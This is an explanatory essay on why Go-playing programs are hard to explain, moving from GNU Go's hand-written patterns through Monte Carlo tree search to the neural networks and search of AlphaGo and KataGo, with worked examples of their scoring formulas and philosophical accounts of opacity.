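# The opacity of learned Go programs and why people rely on them

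## What it means to understand a Go program's move

Early programs for Go, a two-player board game, chose moves using rules written by programmers, who could say afterwards which rule had produced a move. The strongest programs since 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, rely on neural networks, whose internal numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. These programs play better than any human, and players study with them even though nobody can fully explain why they choose one move over another. How much of the explanation is missing depends on what a person wants to know about the move.

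### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and Black starts. The usual board has 19 lines each way and 361 points; the American Go Association's short rules (1991) give 13 by 13 and 9 by 9 as the common smaller sizes. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins. Under area scoring, as defined in course notes from the University of Alberta, a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that only her stones reach. Territory scoring, the Japanese custom, instead counts surrounded empty points and captured stones. According to the University of Bristol's *Basic rules*, different ways of counting almost always produce the same result. White usually receives a few points to compensate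 for moving second.

A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four in the open centre and two in the corner. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties, so a pair in the open has six. When a group loses its last liberty, the opponent captures it and removes it from the board. Black captures a lone white stone in the corner, for example, by occupying both points beside it. The British Go Association's *How to Play* explains that players may not make a move that leaves their own stones without liberties, unless that move captures something.

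The idea of an eye follows from that restriction. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. If white stones surround a black group with two separate eyes, White would have to fill both eyes to capture it. But a white stone in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open, so both moves are illegal. White can never capture such a group, as the American Go Association's one-page rules point out, and players call it alive. A surrounded group with only one eye is dead, because White can fill the outside and then legally play into the eye, capturing the whole group. Life and death are consequences that players worked out from the rules, not rules themselves.

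Ko is a rule against endless repetition. If White captures one black stone and Black could restore the previous position by capturing straight back, Black must first play somewhere else, usually a threat big enough that White has to answer it. A ladder is a zigzag chase in which every move by the chaser threatens capture. Black runs and gains a second liberty, White takes it away from the other side, and this repeats diagonally across the board until the black stones reach the edge and are captured. One black stone already in the path, perhaps fifteen lines away, saves them. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that players consider fair to both sides. For instance, when White invades the corner underneath a black stone, the usual continuation gives White the corner and Black a wall facing the centre.

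Go players expect each other to give reasons like "The ladder doesn't work, so I connected." Such a reason is short, is about something on the board, and would be false if a certain stone were somewhere else.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation that turns some numbers into other numbers. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes the usual arrangement. Small computing units, called neurons, stand in layers. The bottom layer takes in data such as the pixels of a picture, each unit higher up combines what it receives from the layer below, and the top layer yields an answer, "cat" or "dog" for example. In many networks a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ combines them like this:

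a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs 1 and 2, multipliers 3 and −1, and a constant of 0, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. If the second multiplier is −2 instead, the sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0.

The multipliers and the constant are weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every input. The results, the a's, are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

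Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network gives good answers on examples it was not trained on. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the developers choose the type of network, the learning procedure and the data. They do not set the final weights themselves, and to that extent they do not decide how the network solves the problem.

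There are also a great many weights. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* puts the number in AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, at over 60 million. Someone who read one a second without sleeping would need almost two years to finish and would learn little, because a single weight means next to nothing alone. What a network has learned is spread across the strengths of many connections, so it can't be looked up in one place like an entry in a database.

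### Opacity

People complain about "black boxes" for different reasons, and in 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three of them. The first is secrecy, since a company may hide its method so that competitors can't copy it or users game it. The second is lack of skill, since a method may be public but written in code, which most people can't read. The third is the scale of machine learning and the way it works. A procedure that adjusts a huge number of variables at once need not follow steps that match human reasoning, so even a skilled reader with full access can fail to understand it. Disclosure addresses the first problem and education the second, but neither helps much with the third.

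AlphaGo was opaque partly because DeepMind never released its weights. Anyone can download the code and weights of KataGo, a free program that many players now use, and its public documentation even describes the two extra phases of play that settle disputes over dead stones under territory scoring. A club player may be unable to read the code, and a programming course would change that, but even skilled programmers, including KataGo's own developers, cannot tell from the weights why it chose a move. Zednik remarks that developers generally have access to the learned values and are often the first to call for further explanation. The remaining opacity comes from the program's scale and method. In this sense, opacity is the degree to which people with full access to a system still cannot say why it gives a particular output.

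Philosophers of science had encountered this problem earlier, in computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. What counts as relevant can also vary from person to person, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. On this account, most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, as is KataGo's choice of a move, because the computations are too fast and too many for anyone to examine each one.

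The word "relevant" is the weak point in this definition of opacity. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) raises a dilemma about it that applies easily to Go. If we divide the process into large steps, there are only a few, and all are easy to know, since the program rated the available moves and chose the one it rated highest. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Either way, the program might not count as opaque, which can't be right.

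Beisbart argues that Humphreys's account of opacity leaves out understanding. A scientist who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation may still not see which earlier values were the reason for a later one, or be able to say what would have happened had one of them been different. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes the similar point that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and one would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is more useful for Go because it lets us say that a network with tens of millions of weights is more opaque than a program with twenty rules, and that a piece of research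 has made the network a little less opaque.

A Go network is in one respect harder to understand than the simulations Beisbart had in mind. A simulation can be described at the level of the hardware, the computations, or the model that the scientists set out to simulate. Nobody can follow the first two in detail, but the scientists know the model because they put it there, so a climate researcher can at least begin to explain a result from the starting conditions and the laws in the program. The corresponding account of a Go network would be in terms of groups, eyes and ladders. No programmer wrote that account, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the network contains one.

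### Four questions in one

A player who asks "why did it play there?" may want to know any of these:

- What did the program compute?
- Why did it choose this move and not another?
- What does it know about the game?
- When will it fail?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open, so a finding about a Go program is only as useful as the question it answers. Zednik makes a related point about machine learning in general. A bank clerk who enters figures into a loan-assessment program needs to know what the program does with them, the applicant wants to know why it rated her a risk, and the engineer who repairs it needs to know how it works internally.

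Anyone with a suitable computer can get a complete record of what KataGo computed by running it and saving every number. They would then be in the same unenviable position as Susan.

Knowing why the program chose one move over another is closer to what players usually mean by understanding a move. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and finds that people ask why something happened instead of something else, often without naming the alternative. A player wants to know why the program played on the left side when the joseki called for another move in the corner. The paper also reports that people expect one or two causes rather than the full list, and that statistics don't satisfy them without a cause that explains the numbers. A screen showing a 61 per cent chance of winning for one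 move and 58 for the other therefore confirms the program's preference without explaining it.

If a Go program plays elsewhere instead of in the corner, one explanation would be that the corner move needs a ladder, and a white stone on the far side of the board breaks it. This can be tested by removing the white stone, after which the program should switch to the corner. The test matters because a professional commentator can often say why a move is good, but that is a fact about Go and doesn't show that the program chose the move for that reason.

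A program's knowledge extends beyond any single move. The word "know" is loose when applied to a network, but it can mean that the activations track a feature of the game, such as whether a group has two eyes, and that the output depends on it. Zednik notes that networks often learn abstract features like this, which do not correspond to individual weights and explain more of the behaviour than the weights do. These features are easy to miss. Gim argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* that many existing methods of explanation make the computation more visible but leave what the network has learned largely unresolved.

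Correct answers don't settle the question either. Nautilus describes a network that answered questions about photographs roughly as well as the best humans. Researchers tracked which parts of a picture it used to decide whether a window had drapes. It searched the bottom of the picture first and stopped if it found a bed, without checking the window. Apparently, windows with drapes in the training pictures tended to be in bedrooms.

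A rule like that fails when a room has a bed but no drapes. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was riding in a Humvee steered by his neural network when it approached a bridge and swerved. According to Scientific American, he found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell where the road went, and the bridge had none. A medical case in Nautilus is more worrying, because nothing had visibly gone wrong. A team in Pittsburgh trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and the neural networks were the most accurate. Another system produced human-readable rules, one of which was to send asthma patients home. The hospital had always put these patients in intensive care, where they did well, so the records made asthma look harmless. The neural networks had very probably learned the same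 pattern, but their better scores did not reveal it.

Testing can reveal some of these networks' faults even if nobody knows how they work, so Nautilus goes a little too far in concluding that nobody can then predict when they might fail. Pomerleau found his network's fault by trying different images on it, without any theory of its weights, and a patient tester can do the same with Go positions. But Pomerleau knew to look only because the car had swerved, and a full-sized Go board has roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many to test them all.

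## How hand-written rules and random games chose a move

Pomerleau had to guess what his network was using to steer. The developers of GNU Go, the first strong open-source Go program, could instead load a saved game, enter the number of a puzzling move and have the program print the reasons for it. People had written the procedure that generated those reasons, and most of its parts correspond to things Go players already talk about.

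### From groups to points

According to GNU Go's manual, the program starts by finding every set of directly connected stones and counting its liberties. For each set, it searches for a way to capture it, and gives up once the set reaches five liberties. It then works out which sets the opponent cannot cut apart and treats those as one group. For groups that look weak, it runs a separate search for two eyes or an escape route. It uses these results to estimate which player is likely to own each point on the board.

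The program looks for moves only after that. Several modules propose candidates, each with a reason, such as capturing some stones or connecting two groups. Many proposals come from stored patterns, which are small diagrams of stones and empty points with one point marked as the move. The program looks for each pattern everywhere on the board, including rotated and reflected versions. A pattern can also have a condition. GNU Go's *The Pattern Code* gives an example in which a joseki move is good only if a ladder works, so the program plays the next few moves on an internal board to check whether it can capture a particular stone.

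According to its manual, GNU Go values a move by adding up the territory it should gain, its effect on the safety of groups and some minor benefits, then adjusting the total for good or bad local shape. The total is in points of territory, the unit human players use when they count, and the program plays the move with the highest total. It looks ahead only locally, for instance to settle one capture or one connection, and does not search the whole board.

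### A bad move and its repair

In a tuning example from GNU Go (2001), the program was White and had two groups at the bottom of the board. A move at the point K2 would have connected them, but it played J2. The printout gave J2 14.95 points and put K2 seventh with 7.65. These are the reasons behind K2's total, before and after a developer repaired the program:

| Reason for K2 | Before | After |
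|---|---|---|
| Life or death of the group at H3 | none | 13.33 |
| Blocking or expanding territory | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Safety of the group at M3 | none | 0.71 |
| Influence | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Safety of the group at J4 | none | 0.12 |
| Total | 7.65 | 21.81 |

The "before" column has nothing about joining the groups. The only pattern that had matched at K2 was a general one for blocking off an area. The developer drew a new pattern, "connect underneath", with conditions on the liberties of the surrounding stones, and GNU Go then chose K2. The developer knew that the opponent could still cut in rare positions, but accepted this because the move would at least threaten to connect.

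The lack of a pattern for that connection fully explains why the program played J2 instead of K2, since its choice changed when someone added one. Players can rarely test each other's explanations so cleanly.

Developers made other repairs the same way. Later in that game, the program treated a group as dead although its shape was the comb formation, which every player should recognise as alive, according to GNU Go's *OWL TUNING EXAMPLE* (2001). The developer printed the search and found that the program had considered only one defence at the critical point, and it was the wrong one. After the developer added two patterns, GNU Go found the saving move. The manual sorts bad moves by cause: a reason is missing, a reason is false, or the program has put the wrong value on a correct reason. The developer looks in a different part of the code for each cause.

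The printouts also showed when the program had chosen a good move for a bad reason. According to a comment in a copy of GNU Go's test positions hosted by DragonFly BSD, an operating-system project, one test used to pass "for the wrong reason". The program had picked the right corner move because it took the point to be vital to a nearby group's life, "which of course it is not". The network that used the presence of a bed to decide about drapes had the same kind of fault, but researchers needed an experiment to discover it.

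### Patterns that surprised their authors

A program of this type typically held several thousand hand-made patterns (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*). Anyone can read a single pattern, but predicting its effect in combination with thousands of others is harder.

Daniel (2003), in *tuning patch*, told the other GNU Go developers that a couple of pattern changes had fixed two test positions, with no other effects so far. The follow-up began "I spoke too soon" and reported that twelve results had changed, seven for the better and five for the worse. Most of the new failures appeared accidental, and in one the program read life and death better but happened to choose the wrong move.

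The "strategic effect", the part of the valuation that credits a move for making groups safer or weaker, puzzled the developers more than any single pattern. In late 2001 a contributor removed it, and Farneback (2001), in *strategic effect*, quotes a colleague's report that a remarkable number of tests then passed. The contributor then proposed better printouts for "this mysterious value", partly to stop people from removing it because they didn't understand it. Farneback supported this, if someone could find a sensible way to present the information.

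So even the old programs were somewhat opaque to the people who wrote them. The programmers could explain a move afterwards, usually in a few lines, but they could not predict which other moves a change to the program would affect, so they ran tests to find out.

### Random playouts

Hand-written knowledge also improved slowly. Go players measure differences in strength by handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Couëtoux and colleagues describe yearly matches between the best program and strong young players. In 1991 a program called Goliath won with 17 extra stones, and in 1997 Handtalk won with 11. By 2000 no program had won with nine, the largest handicap in regular use. The main obstacle was judging a position quickly and reasonably well. Counting the pieces is a decent start in chess, but Go has no equivalent.

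In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried doing without such judgement. His program, Gobble, finished the game many times with random moves, called random playouts, and rated each candidate move by how often it led to a win. Judging a finished game takes almost no skill, because the program only has to count the score. But Gobble was much weaker than the pattern-based programs, and for several years few people followed up on the idea.

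Random games can overrate a move because a random opponent may miss the reply that refutes it. Suppose Black makes a crude threat and White has 200 legal replies, only one of which refutes it. A random White finds that reply in about one of every 200 playouts, so Black's move looks excellent. More playouts don't help, because they only measure the same misleading average more precisely.

In 2006 two papers dealt with this by combining playouts with tree search, which explores continuations move by move. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, described the program Crazy Stone, and Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied a selection rule with a proof behind it. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

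1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions stored so far.
2. On leaving the tree, finish the game with a random playout.
3. Add the result to the record of every move along the path.
4. Store the first new position, so the tree grows by one.

Once White's refutation has won a few playouts, the search picks it more often, and the win rate of Black's threat falls.

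### Choosing what to try next

"Most promising" needs a definition. If the search always follows the move with the best record, it may drop a good move that lost its first two playouts by bad luck. If it tries all moves equally, it wastes most of its time. Kocsis and Szepesvári borrowed a solution from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Each move gets a score:

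score = win rate + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of playouts from the position, n is the number that began with this move, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as more playouts begin with the move and grows slowly while the search tries other moves.

With c = 1 and N = 100, a search might compare two candidate moves, A and B. Move A has won 36 of 60 playouts, a rate of 0.60, and its bonus is √(4.605 / 60) = 0.277, so it scores 0.877. Move B has won 22 of 40, a rate of 0.55, and its bonus is 0.339, so it scores 0.889. The search tries B next, despite its lower win rate. If B loses that playout, its score drops to 0.872 and A has the higher score again. If B wins, its score rises to 0.896 and the search tries it again. When time runs out, programs commonly play the move with the most playouts,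 which at this point is A.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a suitable constant, their method's chance of choosing a wrong move goes to zero as the playouts accumulate. In their tests on artificial games small enough to solve exactly, plain playouts levelled off at a substantial error rate, while their method kept converging on the correct move. The proof has limited bearing on a real game of Go, where the number of playouts needed may be far more than any computer could run.

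Crazy Stone used Coulom's own formula, which gave each move playouts roughly in proportion to its chance of being better than the move that currently looked best. After looking at the program's tactical mistakes, Coulom used trial and error to add a small bonus for moves that threaten immediate capture.

### Stronger programs with fewer reasons

At first the new method usually lost to the old one. On the 9 by 9 board, Crazy Stone won 25 per cent of its games against GNU Go with four minutes per game and 36 per cent with sixteen. Coulom found that most of its losses came from deep tactics such as ladders, which GNU Go could calculate easily. Random playouts handle ladders badly because a single wrong move makes a ladder fail.

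Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search soon overtook the older ones. Amateur ranks count down from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, and each step is worth about one handicap stone. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) puts the best of the older programs at 6 kyu on a popular Go server and Zen, which used Monte Carlo tree search, at 4 dan, a gain of nine ranks in about five years. Zen's rank placed it in the top 5 per cent of the server's ranked players. On the small board, MoGo beat a professional in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, one of the top professionals, without a handicap in 2009. On the full board, programs still needed large handicaps against professionals. MoGo received nine stones when it beat Kim Myungwan in 2008, and Zen received six when it beat Aoba Kaori in 2010. The best programs stayed at amateur dan level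 until 2015, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

A move by one of these programs is hard to explain. If it plays A, the record shows that A won 36 of 60 playouts. A developer can check which replies the search favoured or replay any of the 60 games, but a single game that Black won through random moves doesn't explain why A is good. Whatever makes A good is spread over all 60 games. Coulom's comments on the matches show how this differs from a hand-written program. GNU Go's advantage was that it could read ladders, and a specific part of its code does this. Crazy Stone's advantage was "a better global understanding of the position", which is a fair description of its play, but no specific part of the program produces that understanding.

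Go programs were therefore already moving from verbal reasons to statistics a decade before AlphaGo. In its basic form, the statistical program was simpler than the rule-based one. A patient person could work through a playout with a board and dice, update the counts and apply the formula by hand. Each step is easy to follow, but there is no short explanation of why the steps lead to a particular move.

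The strongest versions were more complicated. MoGo also credited a move with playouts in which it appeared later on, since a good point in Go often stays good for a while. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, a move has lost the only playout that began with it but won seven of the nine in which Black played it at any time. MoGo combined the two figures and gave the second less weight as more playouts began with the move. With this addition, the program played best with c set to zero, which removes the uncertainty bonus that the proof depends on. As a "possible explanation", Gelly and colleagues suggest that the shared results already keep every move's estimate up to date. They also warn that making the playouts play better can make the whole program play worse. They had full access to a program they had largely written themselves, but they were finding out by experiment what worked and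 then suggesting why.

Some faults were also hard to trace. Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* lists handling several simultaneous fights among the well-known weaknesses of such programs. Players could see this weakness in game after game, but no printout showed a missing pattern the way one had for K2.

Developers also brought back Go knowledge, partly in a new form. MoGo's playouts chose among moves that hand-made patterns recommended, and its best version also used a database of expert games. For each candidate move, the program found a pattern of surrounding stones that occurred often enough in the database and calculated how often the experts had played there. If they had done so in 30 cases out of 100, the move started with a win rate of 0.30, as though it had already been through a few playouts. A developer could still look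 up the pattern and count the games, which was not possible with the neural network that AlphaGo later used to guide its search.

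## How a neural network and tree search choose a move

AlphaGo kept the search tree of the Monte Carlo programs but replaced the parts that had limited them. A neural network's policy output, which gives a probability for each possible next move, replaced pattern statistics for suggesting moves to try. Its value output, which estimates who will win from a position, largely replaced random playouts. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explains that these outputs shrink the tree. The policy output reduces its breadth because the search ignores most moves, and the value output reduces its depth because the search can stop long before the game ends.

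AlphaGo's weights are secret, so KataGo is easier to follow. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo's original design, and the details below are from that version unless a later date is given. Suppose Black is choosing between A, a move on the left side, and B, a joseki move in the corner.

### From the board to the network

KataGo first turns the position into 18 board-sized grids of ones and zeros. One grid marks the player's own stones and another marks the opponent's. Five show where the last five moves were, and one marks the points where ko forbids a move. Ten numbers describe the game as a whole, including the rules in force and the points White gets for moving second.

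Other grids already contain some Go knowledge. Three mark the stones that have one, two or three liberties. Three more mark the stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and another marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. The last two mark areas that are safe even if the opponent plays there any number of times in a row. Hand-written code computes these grids before the network runs, so a small part of KataGo resembles GNU Go. Wu found that without these inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to become equally strong. The inputs are not essential, since AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the same plan, did without them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero handles ladders.

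The network's first layer combines the 18 grids into new ones, called channels. The largest network in Wu's paper had 256 channels per layer. Each number in a channel, called an activation, is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the board, and the layer uses the same weights at every point.

We can choose the weights in such a sum by hand to detect a simple pattern. On the grid of opposing stones, we give each of a point's four neighbours a weight of 1, and we set the constant to −3 and all other weights to 0. A point with four opposing neighbours gets 4 − 3 = 1. A point with three gets 3 − 3 = 0, and a point with fewer also gets 0 because the unit replaces negative totals with zero. The new channel therefore marks every point that opposing stones surround on all four sides. We know what this channel means because we chose its weights, but KataGo's weights come from training, and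 its channels have no labels.

The first layer's neighbourhood is 5 by 5 points, and later layers use 3 by 3. Information can travel two points in the first layer and one in each later layer, so it needs 17 layers to cross a full-sized board. This is a drawback in Go because a threat in the far corner can decide a ko. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says a shortcut for whole-board information was one of the first things he tried. A few of KataGo's layers take the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and use the results to adjust other channels at every point.

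Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, let each point on the board use information from every other point in a single layer, and they calculate from the position how much weight to give each. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that adding transformer layers to a conventional Go network raised its accuracy at recognising ladders from 59 to 80 per cent, and its win rate in full-board test games from 53.6 to 60.9 per cent. Jang tried hard to make transformers beat conventional networks on a small budget, but couldn't.

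KataGo switched to transformers in 2026. In May, KataGo's *Releases* (2026) listed transformer training as experimental, and the game-playing engine could not yet run the networks. According to KataGo's news page, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official release to support them, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the project's public training run in late August, and one of them now has the highest reliable rating there. According to a September notice, training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

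### Policy and value

The network's policy output has 362 probabilities on a full-sized board, one for each point and one for passing. The value output gives the chances of a win, a loss and, under some rules, no result because of endless repetition. KataGo also predicts the final score and which player will own each point.

Suppose the policy output gives move A a probability of 0.40 and move B 0.10. A program could just play the most probable move, A. Jang says a network used this way, with no search, would already beat most human players. But it could not detect that A fails to a particular reply.

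### The search

The search repeats the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search, and Go programmers call each repetition a visit. Instead of using a random playout, it runs the network on the new position and includes the value output in the average for every move along the path. It switches sides at each turn, since a 0.30 chance for White is a 0.70 chance for Black. In the match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo averaged the value output with the result of a quick game played to the end, but DeepMind dropped the quick games in later versions.

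The rule for choosing which move to follow is a relative of the slot-machine formula:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value over the visits to this move, and P is the move's probability in the policy output. n is the number of visits to this move, and N is the total for all moves from this position. The constant c, which was 1.1 in KataGo, sets how much the search explores. As before, the second term is a bonus that shrinks as a move gets more visits, but now it is also proportional to P.

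Here is the comparison after 100 visits, with c = 1.5. The other 30 visits went to other moves.

| Move | P | Q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61 = 0.098 | 0.618 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.10 × 10 / 11 = 0.136 | 0.686 |

The search visits B next. If the new position has a value of only 0.30 for Black, B's average drops to 0.527 and its score to 0.653, which is still higher than A's. After three such values in a row, A has the higher score again. If B's average stays at 0.55 instead, the search visits B eleven times in a row before returning to A.

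The policy output matters most for moves to which it gives a very low probability. In the slot-machine formula, an untried move's n is zero and its bonus is infinite, so the search tries every legal move at least once. Under the new rule, an untried move with P = 0.0001 has a bonus of only 0.0015 after 100 visits. It has no average yet, so KataGo gives it a starting value somewhat below that of the current position. If that value is 0.40 and B stays at 0.55, the bonus has to grow to 0.15, which takes a million visits. KataGo used 1,600 visits per move in Wu's test matches, so in practice the search would never try this move, however good it was.

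Like the older programs, KataGo normally plays the move with the most visits. A move can have a high average after two visits by luck, but it only gets hundreds of visits if its average stays high as the search examines the replies. In its test matches, KataGo used a refinement of this rule, choosing a move with a high average after allowing for uncertainty.

### How training sets P and Q

In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) says AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games which moves were plausible, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. A year after the match with Lee, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and learned only from self-play. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

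In self-play, the program searches before every move and saves two things for each position: the share of visits each move received, and who eventually won. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the policy output closer to the visit shares and the value output closer to the result. The error for the policy output is

error = −Σ π × ln P

where π is a move's share of the visits and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the search ends with 30 per cent of its visits on A, 55 per cent on B and 15 per cent elsewhere. The network had given these 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. Treating the other moves as one, the error is 1.65, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.97 if the network's probabilities matched the visits exactly. Training therefore raises B's probability and lowers A's. The next search in a similar position starts from a better guess and gets further in the same number of visits, which gives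 the network a better target in turn.

This loop also explains much of the opacity. Perhaps B is better because A loses to a ladder ten moves later. The search found that ladder, and anyone can inspect it while the search tree exists. But training uses only the visit shares. After many similar examples, the network gives B a high probability immediately, without showing the ladder. Jang describes training as moving the work of a large computer into a single pass through the network. The weights come to reflect the results of millions of searches without recording the lines of play that led to them.

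If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search won't visit it, and training on the search results will keep its probability low. Self-play therefore mixes random noise into the policy output for the current position, with a weight of one quarter. If the noise for a move with P = 0.0001 happens to be 0.20, its probability in that search becomes 0.05. Wu noticed that a single visit is often not enough to show that an unexpected move is good, so KataGo also guarantees such a move a minimum number of visits, about eight in a search of 600. Most moves boosted by noise are bad, so KataGo removes the extra visits before training unless the search came to favour the move.

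The value output learns more slowly because a whole game yields only one result. KataGo therefore searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, trains only on those, and plays the rest quickly to get through more games. Its predictions of ownership and score also help. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, its ownership prediction will be wrong only in that corner, which locates the mistake in a way the game's result can't. Without these two predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training.

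### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game in Seoul, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players usually preferred the third or fourth line at that stage of a game. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

The one-in-10,000 figure often quoted for AlphaGo's move was an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose it, made by a network that had learned from human games. It didn't measure AlphaGo's chance of winning or how good the move was. It also doesn't mean that AlphaGo picked the move by chance, since the search compares moves by their values as well as their probabilities.

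A move with P = 0.0001 should hardly ever get a visit, so AlphaGo's settings must have allowed the search to visit this one. In the example above, raising c from 1.5 to 5 cuts the number of visits needed from a million to 90,000, and Jang believes that AlphaGo used tens of thousands of visits per move in this match. A higher starting value for untried moves would reduce the number needed further. Once the search had visited the move, a good value output could quickly bring it more visits, regardless of what humans would have played.

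Roughly, AlphaGo played move 37 because its search found positions after it that the network valued highly. This doesn't explain why the network valued them. The stone was useful a hundred moves later, which makes it a good move but doesn't show that anything in AlphaGo's calculation corresponded to that future use. Researchers could test this by changing nearby stones, as with the broken ladder, but nobody outside DeepMind has the weights.

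Anyone can make a similar comparison with KataGo. Since 2024, it has come with an additional network that imitates human players, so a user can see both how likely a human is to play a move and how highly KataGo rates it.

### What the user can see

Most players use KataGo through another program that displays its results on a board. KaTrain, for example, animates the expected continuation when the user points at a move. These are the usual figures:

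| On the screen | What it is |
|---|---|
| Visits | How many times the search followed the move |
| Win rate | The average value after the move, over those visits |
| Expected continuation | The line of play that the search currently prefers after the move |
| Policy | The network's probability for the move before any search |
| Ownership | The predicted owner of each point, often as shading |
| Score | The predicted margin in points |

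Since 2025, KataGo has also reported a number for how strongly it favors each move, which is useful when its choice doesn't depend on visits alone.

A player can learn a lot from this display. If she wanted to play A, she can place the stone there and look at the reply. If White cuts and captures five stones, that is an ordinary reason not to play A, and she can check it by reading the sequence herself. Crazy Stone could show only random games, whereas KataGo shows the moves that a very strong program predicts for both players. For tactical mistakes, this continuation often explains why the program chose one move over another.

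The expected continuation explains much less when nothing gets captured. It might run for twelve quiet moves and stop, showing the player only a slightly higher win rate than after A. The win rate also needs careful interpretation. With perfect play, every position is either won or lost for Black (leaving aside draws and repetitions), so Wu reads a 70 per cent win rate as a sign that the program is still unsure.

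The ownership map comes a little closer to explaining the program's choice. If it shows a black group as 60 per cent safe after move A and 80 per cent safe after move B, a player can reasonably suspect that the program prefers B because it makes the group safer. But the network calculates ownership and win rate separately from the same activations, so both figures can change together without one causing the other. A player could test the suspicion by adding a stone that makes the group safe in both cases and seeing whether the preference for B disappears.

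The display also stays the same when the network behind it changes. The analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer, with the same number of visits as before, and that customers could expect fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Customers who opened an old game afterwards would see the same columns with different numbers, and no explanation of why the new network's evaluations differed from the old one's.

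Anyone can trace the 0.40 for A back through KataGo's layers to the 18 grids, but in the largest network of the 2020 paper the trace includes roughly eight billion multiplications. When GNU Go undervalued K2, its printout had no row for connecting the two groups, so a developer could see what to add. If KataGo undervalues B, its record lists no reasons, only a P and value outputs that are too low. The usual remedy is more training.

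## Why more computing power and data make moves harder to explain

More training usually makes KataGo stronger, but it doesn't give players any more explanation of its moves. Since GNU Go, each new generation of Go programs has used more computing power and data than the last and played better, but its moves have come with less explanation. This suggests that as developers put more computing power and data into a program, it becomes harder for anyone to say why it chose a move.

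The history of Go programs alone can't prove that more computing power and data make moves harder to explain, because developers also changed the method each time. GNU Go followed handwritten rules, MoGo counted playouts, and DeepMind's programs used trained networks. A fair test has to compare programs that differ in scale but not in method, or the other way round.

### Who has made the claim

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the usual starting point, although it is about which methods work best. Researchers can build their own knowledge into a program, or they can use general methods, chiefly search and learning, that improve as computers get faster. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and even holds back progress. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers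 who had hoped to win with human understanding of the game. A similar pattern followed in Go about 20 years later.

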